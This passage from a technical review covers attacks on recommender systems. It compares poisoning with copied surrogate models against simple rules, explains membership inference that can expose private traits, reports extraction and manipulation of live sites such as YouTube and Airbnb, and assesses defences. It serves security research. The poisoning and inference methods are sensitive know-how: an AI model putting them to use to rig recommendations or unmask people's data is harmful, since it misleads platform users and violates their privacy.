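If a rough copy is nearly as good as a close one, an attacker might do without a copy. Two recent studies compare planned attacks with simple rules, such as pairing the promoted item with random or popular items. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced DDSP, a method that raises the promoted item together with items that users already like and avoids repeating items in the fake histories. Its SASRec surrogate was trained on 10% of the real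 interactions, whereas the attacker in Xie and colleagues' comparison had all the real interactions. Both studies used fake users equal to 1% of the real ones.

The table shows the share of real users whose top 10 (for SASRec and CL4SRec) or top 20 (for BPR and LightGCN) included a promoted item. The first two rows come from Zhao and colleagues, who promoted a single unpopular product, and the others from Xie and colleagues, who promoted five random items. DDSP was the best planned attack in every row, combined with SharpAP in the last two.

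| Target model | Dataset | No attack | Best simple rule | Best planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Beauty | 0.01% | 0.03% | 4.3% |
| CL4SRec | Beauty | about 0% | 0.06% | 3.2% |
| BPR | MovieLens-1M | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| LightGCN | Amazon books | 0.158% | 0.160% | 0.207% |

The simple rules achieved almost nothing, so the surrogate helped. The gains were much larger for the two sequential recommenders, even though the attacker had less data there. One likely reason is that a sequential model learns which items follow which, and a fake history can influence that directly. For the Amazon books, even the best attack reached only about one extra user in 2,000.

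Attacks planned with a surrogate did not always transfer to other models. Another method in the first study, CLeaR, got the product shown to 3.5% of Beauty users when the target was SASRec, the same type of model as the surrogate, but to only 0.3% when the target was CL4SRec. DDSP's share fell much less, from 4.3% to 3.2%. Both studies trained their surrogates on real data, so their results show that a surrogate is useful, but not that one extracted through queries would be.

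A third study, *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), found that simple rules do well against generative recommenders, which write out a code for the next item piece by piece instead of scoring every item in the catalogue. Platforms have begun to use such models for short videos. The attacker chooses a popular item as a trigger and tries to make the recommender suggest the promoted item straight after it. Each fake history contains a few companion items, then the trigger, then the promoted item.

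AlignPoison queries the target, without training a surrogate, to find short histories after which the target already recommends the trigger. It favours histories made of items the target often recommends. In one example, the trigger was a popular digital caliper and the promoted item was a metal clamp. For a user who had just chosen the caliper, the clamp was outside the top 50 recommendations before the attack and first afterwards.

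The next table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of users with the promoted item in their top ten. Fake histories made up 1% of the training data.

| Fake histories | Industrial products | Office products | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random companions, no trigger | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random companions and trigger | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| DDSP, adapted to use the trigger | 43.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
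| AlignPoison | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect came from the trigger. Random companions did about as well as the adapted version of DDSP on industrial products and better on the other two datasets, though DDSP was not designed for this task. Choosing companions by querying the target helped most with short videos and took few queries. When fake histories made up 0.5% of the data, a limit of 100 queries gave a gain of 22.5 points on short videos, compared with 23.2 with the full set of candidates. By comparison, extracting a surrogate in the 2021 study took 5,000 histories, each with dozens of lists.

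These figures count only users whose latest item is the trigger, so they are not comparable with the 4.3% for DDSP on Beauty. A seller who wants to reach everyone would need many triggers, or a method that works without them. AlignPoison also assumes that the attacker can submit any history to the recommender and see the resulting list, which is the same access that extraction requires.

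## Finding out whose data trained the recommender

Membership inference is a way to find out whose data a platform used to train its recommender, whereas poisoning adds records to the training data. These people are called members of the training set.

### How the inference works

A model usually fits the data it learned from better than data it has not seen, and that difference can reveal whether a person's data was used in training. Zhang, Ren and colleagues were the first to look for this difference in recommenders, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021). Their attacker knows which items a person chose and which items the platform recommended to that person, but sees no scores.

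The attacker first needs a way to compare items. A program learns a vector for each item from a separate set of ratings, so that items with similar audiences have similar vectors. It averages the vectors of the items the person chose, does the same for the items recommended to them, and subtracts one average from the other. A small difference suggests the recommender has learned this person's tastes.

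The attacker also has to know how small the difference should be for a member, and the platform will not supply examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a practice recommender, called a shadow model, on some users' records and leave other users out. Because the attacker knows which users are in this training set, they can train a small neural network to tell members from non-members, then apply it to the real platform.

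A shadow model differs from a surrogate, because the attacker trains it on user records instead of the target's answers. Some attacks use both.

Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack rates a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. When the shadow model was the same type as the target and used similar data, the attack reached 0.987 on Amazon's digital music reviews. Using a different type of shadow model lowered the AUC from 0.929 to 0.827 in a test on Last.fm data but raised it from 0.871 to 0.931 in another on MovieLens-1M, so the shadow model does not always have to resemble the target closely.

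### What membership can reveal

An attacker learns little from finding out that someone's data trained a film site's recommender, but much more when the people in a training set have something private in common, such as an illness. Anyone in the training set of a recommender for treatment plans is probably a patient. A dating service for gay men raises the same problem.

But the attacker in these experiments already knows the person's history. Someone who has seen what a neighbour bought from a health shop learns almost nothing more by finding out that the shop trained on those purchases. Finding out whose data was used does more harm when the history comes from elsewhere and seems harmless. Suppose a hospital trains a recipe recommender on data from its kidney patients. Someone who knows only what a neighbour likes to cook could then find out that the neighbour is a kidney patient.

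A narrower attack tests whether a single record, such as one purchase, was in the training data. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System*, give the example of a health recommender, where a record of HIV treatment is far more sensitive than one of flu treatment. They also warn that a recommender may score an item highly because it is popular or because similar people chose it. The attack could then report a record that was never in the training data.

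Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could also use the same test to check whether a platform has used their data.

### A surrogate to supply the scores

It is harder to infer whose data trained a sequential recommender, because the model builds a personal list from any history it receives. The list for someone outside the training data may therefore suit them almost as well as the list for someone in it. The scores behind the lists might still differ, but the platform hides them.

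In *Membership Inference Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2023), Zhu, Wu and colleagues tried to infer membership by first extracting a surrogate, a copy of the target model. According to He and colleagues, the attacker then trains a shadow model in the same way to get labelled examples, because the surrogate's training doesn't show who was in the target's training set. A classifier uses the surrogate's scores, ranks and item similarities to decide whether a person was a member.

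Zhu, Wu and colleagues offer two versions for an attacker with little data. One makes extra histories by swapping items for their nearest neighbours among the surrogate's item vectors. The other is data-free and generates histories autoregressively, as in the 2021 extraction method. The data-free version is less effective, according to He and colleagues. One likely reason is that the attacker never queries the target with real people's histories, so the surrogate learns little about how the target treats its members.

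The surrogate also can't contain more information about the training set than the target's lists revealed, so in principle an attacker could make the same inference from the saved lists. Extraction is convenient because it pools thousands of answers into a model that gives exact scores for any history, but copying errors may hide the small difference between members and non-members. Those scores are the main reason to build the surrogate, but He and colleagues say that the scores' contribution to this attack remains underexplored.

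### Inference from the lists alone

An attacker may not need to build any model. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts with opening an empty account. The platform has no history for this account, so it recommends its most popular items. The attacker then checks whether the target person's recommendations are closer to that person's history or to the popular items.

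Let $v_x$, $v_t$ and $v_p$ be the average item vectors of the history, the person's list and the empty account's list. The attacker calls the person a member if

$$\lVert v_p-v_t\rVert>\lVert v_x-v_t\rVert$$

For example, if the history vector $v_x$ is (0.8, 0.2), the list vector $v_t$ is (0.7, 0.3) and the popular-item vector $v_p$ is (0.1, 0.9), the list is 0.14 from the history and 0.85 from the popular items. The attacker therefore infers that the user's data trained the recommender.

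Chi and colleagues compared this list-only rule with the method of Zhang and colleagues and with a later refinement of that method. They tested each of the other two methods with two different shadow models, which gave four results. The table shows the accuracy of the list-only rule first and the best of those four results second. Ta-feng is a dataset of supermarket purchases. ICF compares items directly, NCF is a neural network, and the other three are sequential recommenders.

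| Target | MovieLens-1M | Beauty | Ta-feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICF | 0.793 / 0.582 | 0.815 / 0.520 | 0.981 / 0.950 |
| NCF | 0.968 / 0.502 | 0.620 / 0.571 | 0.856 / 0.947 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.808 / 0.868 | 0.693 / 0.572 | 0.645 / 0.579 |
| Caser | 0.986 / 0.984 | 0.727 / 0.916 | 0.977 / 0.897 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.983 / 0.950 | 0.923 / 0.890 | 0.991 / 0.939 |

The list-only rule won in 12 of the 15 cases. Chi and colleagues write that it won every comparison on MovieLens-1M, but BERT4Rec is an exception. The rule took 3.7 seconds on average, while the refined rival took 2.7 hours. On Beauty and Ta-feng it never mistook a non-member for a member, but it missed many members, finding only 24% of them with NCF on Beauty.

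Taking the best of four results makes the rival attacks look better than they would in practice, because a real attacker couldn't tell in advance which shadow model would work. But the rivals also had a hard task, because every shadow model listed in the appendix to *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* differed from the target in both design and training data. Chi and colleagues did not test the extraction attack of Zhu, Wu and colleagues, so the table doesn't show whether a surrogate would have done better.

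### Non-members who are not new customers

The high accuracy is due in large part to how the researchers set up the tests. The recommender gave members personal lists and gave every non-member the most popular items. An attacker could therefore identify members just by checking whether a list was personal or contained the most popular items. Zhang and colleagues used the same setup in 2021.

Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise this assumption themselves in *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems*. On a real platform, non-members include people who opted out of data collection or whose activity falls outside the period the training data covers. The platform may well use these people's histories to personalise their lists, so the 2024 rule would probably classify them as members.

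Their 2026 attack is for hybrid recommenders, which also use facts such as a person's age, gender and occupation, and can therefore personalise a list for someone with no history. The attacker makes two queries about the same person, one with the history and personal details and one with the details alone. The second answer is the reference list, with average vector $v_r$. The attacker infers membership if

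$$\rho=\frac{\lVert v_t-v_h\rVert}{\lVert v_t-v_r\rVert}<1$$

where $v_h$ is the average vector of the history. With the figures from the earlier example and a $v_r$ of (0.4, 0.6), $\rho$ is 0.33, which points to a member.

On two hybrid recommenders and two sizes of MovieLens dataset, the attack was 75% to 93% accurate. Attacks that relied on shadow models were 49% to 55% accurate, which is close to guessing, though their shadow models had again been trained on very different data.

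A shadow model might still help to choose the cut-off. On a recommender called Heater with MovieLens-1M, the attack was 84% accurate with the cut-off at 1. When Chi and colleagues set the cut-off so that only 1% of non-members were mistaken for members, the attack found 98% of the real members, so a better cut-off than 1 exists. Finding it requires some known members and non-members, which a good shadow model could supply.

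Even an attack that finds 98% of members and wrongly flags only 1% of non-members leaves a lot of doubt about any one person. If an attacker tests 10,000 people and 100 are members, the attack finds 98 of them but also flags 99 non-members, so it is wrong about roughly half the people it flags.

The ratio also shows only that the history influenced the list. That would be evidence that the history was in the training data if histories outside it had little effect on the recommender's lists, but a sequential recommender's lists depend on those histories too.

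### Copies made to give members away

The best evidence that copying a recommender helps reveal whose data trained it comes from recommenders built on language models. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) distil a small model from the target. They first train it mainly to imitate the target on known non-members, then mainly to predict the correct labels on known members. They don't aim for a faithful copy, and the resulting model treats the two groups more differently than the target does. The attacker can see inside this model, so a classifier can identify members from its confidence, its errors and the numbers in one of its inner layers.

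The next table gives the AUC when the target was a T5 language model. The direct method, Min-k%++, needs no copy and uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a record.

| Dataset | Shadow model | Direct method | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.FM | 0.638 | 0.655 | 0.667 |
| MovieLens | 0.677 | 0.860 | 0.901 |
| Book-Crossing | 0.554 | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Delicious | 0.518 | 0.627 | 0.682 |

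The distilled copy is clearly better than the shadow model, and on MovieLens it raised accuracy from 60% to 85%. Its AUC is only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the direct method's. Li and colleagues report very low accuracy for the direct method, 27% on MovieLens, but its AUC of 0.860 means it ranks members well and the cut-off was in the wrong place.

This attacker also has far more information than someone who copies a shop's recommender from its lists. Distillation here needs the target's probabilities, which a top-k list leaves out, and the attacker already knows 5% of the members (400 records for MovieLens).

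A surrogate therefore seems to add less to membership inference than to manipulation. If a platform shows strangers its bestsellers, an attacker can see that list within seconds from an empty account, without a surrogate. A surrogate is more useful when the platform personalises every list and hides its scores, if the attacker has real histories similar to the training data. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the extraction attack and the list-only rule against the same sequential recommender, with non-members who also get personal lists.

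### What this means for data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. That includes the claim that a named woman's purchases trained a certain recommender, so anyone who infers this is handling personal data, even if they built the surrogate entirely from invented histories. If her presence in the training data reveals an illness or a sexual orientation, the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data apply. A wrong guess is still information about her, and may be more damaging than a correct one.

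It is harder to say whether the surrogate itself contains personal data. Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A data-free copy that barely separates members from non-members probably doesn't contain personal data under this test, but a copy like that of Li and colleagues might. A copyist who never saw a customer record therefore can't assume that the law doesn't apply, and a regulator would need evidence about the particular copy.

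A successful laboratory attack shows a risk that a company has to deal with, but it does not establish that the company broke the law. Chi and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far when they write that revealing whose data trained a recommender violates the GDPR and California's privacy act.

Copying also weakens the right to erasure. If a customer asks a platform to delete her data, the owner can remove its influence by retraining. To reduce the computation, some recommenders train separate sub-models on separate parts of the data, so that the owner has to retrain only one. Retraining the original does not change a surrogate extracted earlier. The person holding the surrogate has no list of the people whose data trained it and could not remove her influence even if willing. Deletion can also make some of the remaining users easier to identify, as happened in experiments cited by He and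 colleagues when the most exposed users were removed.

Owners can limit the leak with differential privacy, which adds noise in training so that no single person's records change the model much. The protection extends to copies, since a copy learns only from the model's answers. But the noise also makes the recommendations worse. In one study that He and colleagues cite, a defence that was 40% effective cut the recommender's performance by 90%. Weaker noise does less harm to performance but also gives less protection. When Chi and colleagues added noise to members' histories in one of their 2026 tests, the strongest setting reduced the attack's accuracy from 91% to 51%, but a milder one left it at 78%.

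## Whether the results carry over to live platforms

Most of the results so far come from researchers' own computers, where the target model answers any query immediately and never changes. Shops and social networks differ from this, mostly in ways that hinder the attacker. The table lists the usual assumptions, how each compares with a deployed service, and how the difference affects copying and the transfer of attacks.

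| Assumption in the experiments | On a live platform | Copying | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copyist can submit any invented history | An account builds its history by acting | Harder | Little direct effect |
| Lists have 100 items | Lists are often much shorter | Harder | Weaker, because the copy is worse |
| The copyist knows the catalogue | Outsiders see part of it, and it changes | Harder | Weaker for items missing from the copy |
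| The copyist knows the architecture | Most owners keep it private | Harder | Weaker |
| The target stands still | Owners retrain and replace models | Harder | Weaker as the copy ages |
| The item history is the only input | Location, stock, payment and other signals count too | Harder | Weaker |
| All invented activity counts | Fraud checks discount some of it | Harder | Weaker |
| A promoted item competes with 100 random ones | It competes with the best of the catalogue | No effect | No effect, but laboratory success looks greater than it is |

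### Querying through an account

In an experiment, the copyist's program passes a history straight to the model. On a live service with personal recommendations, the copyist has to open an account and then click, watch or rate each item in turn. The 5,000 histories in Yue and colleagues' tests would need 5,000 accounts, or one account whose history the copyist clears 5,000 times. At 50 items per history, that is 250,000 actions.

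For *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang and colleagues collected lists from real websites at four requests a minute, far below the sites' limits. At that pace, collecting 250,000 lists would take 43 days, and collecting the million lists used in the MovieLens experiment would take 174. Someone who ignored the sites' rules could go faster by using many connections, but would be more likely to be caught.

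These queries also add invented clicks to the platform's data. If the owner trains the next model on those clicks, a large extraction could slightly alter the recommender the copyist is trying to reproduce.

Live platforms also return shorter lists. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, found about 20 recommendations beside a YouTube video, five beside an eBay product, four on Amazon and three on Yelp. A surrogate can learn the order of 99 neighbouring pairs from a list of 100 but only four from a list of five, so the copyist would need about 25 times as many lists to collect the same number of pairs. Endlessly scrolling feeds reveal more, but only if the user keeps scrolling.

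A platform's catalogue can be a bigger obstacle to copying than the list of recommendations it returns. SASRec and similar surrogates learn a vector for every item, which suits a film service whose titles stay for years. The social network X removes posts older than 48 hours from its main feed before ranking, so a surrogate's vectors for individual posts would be useless within two days. To copy such a feed, the surrogate would have to learn from features that carry over to new posts, such as the author and the text.

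### Several stages and many signals

X offers a detailed public example of a production recommender, because it has released much of the code for its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes the version of August 2026. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from strangers, and Phoenix cuts millions of possible posts down to a small set. A Transformer then predicts how likely this user is to react to each candidate in various ways, and the software combines the predictions:

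$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $w_a$ is a fixed weight. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report to the moderators.

Suppose the model gives a user a 4% chance of liking a post, 0.2% of replying, 0.1% of copying the link and 0.003% of reporting it. The first three add 0.020, 0.010 and 0.020 to the post's score and the last subtracts 0.007, for a total of 0.043. If the user doesn't follow the author, the software multiplies this by 0.75, which gives 0.032. It also lowers the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the feed, spreads similar posts apart and can raise posts by authors with few followers.

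A copyist sees only the finished feed. A post may be missing because Phoenix never selected it, because its predicted reactions were weak, or because a safety filter removed it. A surrogate could still imitate the combined result, but it would need more data than a copy of a model that simply scores every item. An attack that succeeds on the surrogate may also fail on the platform because it raises a post's score without getting the post through candidate selection.

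Ranking against 100 random items also becomes more misleading as the catalogue grows. A post that ranks above 99% of a million others would usually place in the top three of such a test, even though about 10,000 posts would rank above it on the platform.

Other services had their own rules when Yang, Gong and Cai tested them. Yelp recommended only restaurants in the same city, and some entries stayed on its lists whatever the researchers did, perhaps because they were sponsored. Amazon replaced its "People who viewed this also viewed" list with one based on purchases once a product had sold more than about five times in a certain period. A surrogate trained only on item histories would not capture these rules, or would fit their effects as if they reflected customers' tastes.

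Fraud checks affect the attack more directly. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group that shares a link to a post and reports it should have much less effect. eBay gave far more weight to visits from registered users than to visits from anonymous users. The attacker can't learn these rules from a copy trained on ordinary lists, because such lists rarely show how the platform treats suspicious activity.

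### Models that change

In October 2026, Elon Musk, who owns X, announced a new ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a new candidate-selection model that looks for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X has not disclosed how much influence these have compared with likes and replies, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* adds that the announcement doesn't make clear how widely they have been rolled out. If X made such a change while a copyist was collecting lists over 43 days, the copyist would train one surrogate on lists from two different systems.

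A copy can remain useful after some updates to the original. Retraining on a few more days of purchases probably leaves most links between products intact, but a new architecture or objective could change many of them. The experiments provide little evidence of how fast the copy's agreement with the original falls after updates, because the original stays fixed while the copy is trained.

Frequent updates help poisoning, though, because fake activity has no effect until the platform processes it. Yang, Gong and Cai saw changes in the services' recommendation lists 24 to 48 hours after their fake visits. An attacker who gets results that quickly can drop what fails and repeat what works, so they have less need for a surrogate to predict the outcome.

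### Copying real websites

Zhang and colleagues tested the copying step on four live services in 2021. They trained surrogates on lists from Airbnb, Amazon, NetEase Music and the MovieLens website, without knowing the first three sites' algorithms. They then measured how many of each surrogate's recommendations matched the site's own, which is similar to Agreement@k.

| Site | Items collected | Share of the site's items | Overlap, top 5 | Overlap, top 20 |
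|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97% | 96% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 20% | 93% | 88% |
| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.6% | 83% | 66% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 0.1% | 81% | – |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | – | 78% | 75% |
| Amazon, whole site | 50,000 | 0.014% | 75% | 50% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | – | 73% | 82% |

These overlaps are higher than most of the Agreement@10 figures for sequential recommenders, but the task was easier. On Airbnb, Amazon and NetEase Music, the researchers copied lists of related items rather than personal recommendations, so they did not have to build a made-up user's click history one item at a time.

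They also drew the test items from the items they had already collected. The surrogate had therefore probably seen many of the lists it had to reproduce, and the overlap for products outside the sample could be much lower. This may not matter to someone interested in one neighbourhood or one product category. The Manhattan figures suggest that an ordinary visitor could copy a small, well-sampled part of a site.

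### Manipulating real websites without a copy

The 2017 experiment by Yang, Gong and Cai tested the other half of the problem. Their targets were co-visitation recommenders, which suggest items that the same people tend to visit. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people visited items $i$ and $j$ together, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the total visits to each, the similarity on YouTube, according to a description by its own engineers, was

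$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

A video with 1,000 views might share 200 viewers with a popular video that has 50,000 views, and 20 with an obscure one that has 500. The formula gives similarities of 0.000004 and 0.00004, so the obscure video scores ten times higher with a tenth of the shared viewers. YouTube excluded videos below a minimum view count, but among the rest the formula favoured little-known ones. In the 2021 pollution tests on sequential models, by contrast, the least popular items were usually the hardest to promote.

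The researchers' program visited pairs of items to make them look related. They ran it from a single computer against YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, spending about a week estimating what they couldn't see and three weeks on the attack. On each service they tried to promote 20 items and push 20 others off the recommendation lists.

On YouTube, more than half of the attempts succeeded, and each promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had over 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, not views of the promoted video. On Yelp, the promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn a profile rose about 15 places. The success rate was lower on eBay than on YouTube, which the researchers attribute to eBay hiding its view counts.

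This is good evidence that outsiders could manipulate deployed recommenders with modest resources, but weaker evidence about present systems. None of the five sites used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and Yang, Gong and Cai said it was unclear whether their attack would work on the neural recommender that YouTube had recently introduced.

The attack did not use a trained copy, but a week of estimation from the recommender's public lists produced a rough model of it. In simulations, an attacker who had only the lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every visit count. This suggests that a better copy could have made this type of attack at most about three times as effective.

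Zhang and colleagues copied live sites without attacking them, while Yang, Gong and Cai attacked live sites without training a surrogate. Offline tests remain common even when researchers work for a platform. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 users sampled from MovieLens to test attacks on recommenders made of language-model agents, although four of its five authors work at Amazon.

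The missing combined test doesn't show that an attack planned on a copied recommender would fail against the original. Researchers have good reasons not to manipulate what real customers see, and a seller who succeeded would have little reason to publish the method. But without that test, a platform can't use the laboratory figures to estimate how likely such an attack is. It could test the risk safely by having a team copy its recommender from outside and then try the planned attack on a separate version that no customer uses.

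### What a surrogate adds to cheaper methods

Even if such an attack worked, an attacker would need a reason to prefer it to simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues' offline results give a rough idea of the benefit. They compared their surrogate-based poisoning with a simple rule, in which fake users choose the promoted items along with popular ones, and with an attack designed with full knowledge of the algorithm and its data. The table shows the approximate percentage of a matrix factorisation recommender's top-ten places that went to promoted items.

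| Dataset | Fake users, as a share of real ones | Simple rule | Surrogate | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| MovieLens-100K | 3% | 2.7 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| MovieLens-100K | 5% | 12.4 | 25.4 | 31.2 |
| Amazon digital music | 1% | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Amazon digital music | 3% | 5.7 | 16.9 | 22.4 |
| Amazon digital music | 5% | 20.0 | 35.9 | 47.8 |

The attack with full knowledge did better than the surrogate throughout, despite Zhang and colleagues' general claim to outperform such attacks. The surrogate still beat the simple rule by a wide margin.

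An attacker can make up for a simpler attack by using more fake accounts. On MovieLens, the simple rule achieved with 3% fake users what the surrogate-based attack achieved with 1%. To match the simple rule's 12.4 at 5%, the surrogate-based attack would need about 3.4%, if its success rises steadily between the tested points. The surrogate therefore saves between a third and two thirds of the fake accounts. This helps when accounts are expensive or easy to detect, but when they are cheap, collecting thousands of lists to train the surrogate may cost more than it saves.

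Buying likes or views requires no knowledge of the model, but the effect depends on how the platform uses them. X's formula multiplies its weights by predicted probabilities, not by the number of likes, so 1,000 bought likes don't add 500 points to a post's score. According to X's comments on the code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Bought likes from accounts unlike the intended audience should therefore help little, though they could still make a post look popular to readers. Manipulating recommendations based on purchases costs more. Yang, Gong and Cai did not attack purchase-based lists because the attacker would have had to buy the products.

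Published code can make much of the copying unnecessary. X released a new version of its feed code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). In May, X added a pipeline that outsiders can run from start to finish (X release notes, 2026). The release of 13 August added the working weights and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that outside researchers had already trained and run the scoring system independently.

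People who want more reach have used the releases directly. One developer turned the May code into *x-algo* (2026), a "growth toolkit" that scores and improves draft posts. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explains to musicians how the code treats video, replies and links. Both could read the rules in the code instead of querying X thousands of times and inferring them from the lists it returned.

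A surrogate might fill some gaps in the code. The August release includes synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments, and a model trained on synthetic users would not predict what real users will do. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld its Grok-based systems for predicting rule-breaking, to keep spammers from evading them. An attacker who knows the formula but not the predictions could collect real feeds and train a surrogate with the published architecture. The attacker would not have to guess the design, but would still need accounts, histories and up-to-date answers.

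Outsiders also have to trust that the live feed runs the published code. In July, Musk promised to open the rest of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The researchers who independently ran Phoenix showed that the code works, but not that the live feed uses it. Comparing real feeds with the published code's output would be a more direct check, and an auditor would need much the same access to accounts and lists as someone copying the recommender.

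## How an owner can limit copying or prove it

An owner can make the lists less useful for training a surrogate, or hide a pattern in them that would later identify a copy.

### Random items in the list

Zhao and colleagues tested a simple way to make the lists less useful for copying. They replaced ten of the 100 items in each list with random products and then copied a NARM model trained on Beauty. To copy it, they used random histories, the 2021 autoregressive method, and LLM4MEA, their own attack in which a language model simulates the customer.

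| Attack | Agreement@10, normal lists | Agreement@10, with random items | Recall@10, normal lists | Recall@10, with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random histories | 0.626 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.365 |
| 2021 method | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.397 |

Ten random products per list train the surrogate on preferences the target does not have. The 2021 method was already performing badly, so its performance had less room to fall. The noise may even have helped it a little, because about a tenth of its picks now came from products the target rarely recommends.

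The defence reduced LLM4MEA's agreement by 30% but its Recall@10 by only 15%, so it hinders somebody planning a manipulation more than it hinders a rival shop that just wants a working recommender.

A copyist might also be able to remove the noise. If the platform draws new random items for every request, the copyist can send the same history twice and keep only the items that appear both times. About 81 of the 100 genuine items would remain, and a random product would almost never appear in both lists. The platform could prevent this by always giving the same random items for the same history. Zhao and colleagues did not test this attack or the defence.

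### What the noise costs customers

Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on recommendations as slight, but they did not measure it. If the software chooses the ten positions at random, each genuine item has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing, so the platform's own Recall@10 should fall by about 10%.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones, and by 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, the method it used ten years earlier. If the loss grows in proportion to the noise, making one title in ten random would reduce engagement by 1.6%, or two fifths of what Netflix gained by replacing matrix factorisation. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a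 viewer who loses one good suggestion can choose another.

Some platforms accept a little noise in their recommendations. For about two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou swapped random videos into people's feeds to learn how they reacted to videos the recommender would not have chosen. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports no effect on how long people stayed. It withholds the exact rate for commercial reasons, but the published totals suggest that random videos made up roughly 0.7% of what these users saw. A defence that replaces one item in ten would add about 14 times as much noise.

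### Shorter lists

Zhao and colleagues also suggest shorter lists, since few users read 100 recommendations. A shop page that shows four related products would lose little from this. On Netflix's home page, however, Zielnicki and colleagues report that the first ten rows of ten titles account for the vast majority of engagement from recommendations. A severe cut there would hide titles that people choose.

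A copyist can partly make up for shorter lists by sending more queries, and cutting the lists to 50 items made only a modest difference to the copies that Zhang and Liu trained. Short lists should hinder an autoregressive attack more, because it would have fewer items to choose from at each step, but a copyist can avoid that problem by querying with random histories. Even a weak limit may have legal value, because trade secret law requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep a secret.

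### Lists designed to mislead

Changes to recommendation lists that are chosen to mislead a surrogate model should harm it more than random changes that reduce recommendation quality for customers by the same amount. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2023) introduced the first such defence for recommenders, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO). While training the target model, the owner also trains a student model to imitate it from its lists, as a copyist would. GRO then finds changes to the lists that would raise the student's loss and trains the target to make them.

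A ranked list has no gradient, because an item is either in a position or not. GRO therefore writes the list as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each item in the catalogue. Multiplying this table by the student's scores gives those scores in list order, so GRO can calculate how the student's loss would change with each entry. For each position, it picks the item whose entry would raise the loss fastest.

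In the earlier example, the target's list was A, B, C and the surrogate scored these items 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0. If the surrogate is the student and it scores the three random items, D, E and F, at 0.2, 1.6 and 0.5, the slopes of the loss for the three positions are −1/2, 1/6 and −1/3. The slope for an entry is the position's slope times the student's score for the item. The most misleading list is therefore D, B, D, which puts the item the student scores lowest in first place.

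A real list cannot contain D twice, and customers might not want D at all. GRO therefore only pushes the target towards the misleading list, by adding this loss to its normal training:

$$L_{swap}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\;s(a_i)-s(a'_i)+m\big)$$

Here $s$ is the target's score, $a_i$ is the item now in position $i$, $a'_i$ is the misleading item for that position, and $m$ is a margin. In the example, this loss pushes the target to score D above A and C, while the target's ordinary loss pulls it back towards what customers want. A weight balances the two losses, and the owner discards the student after training.

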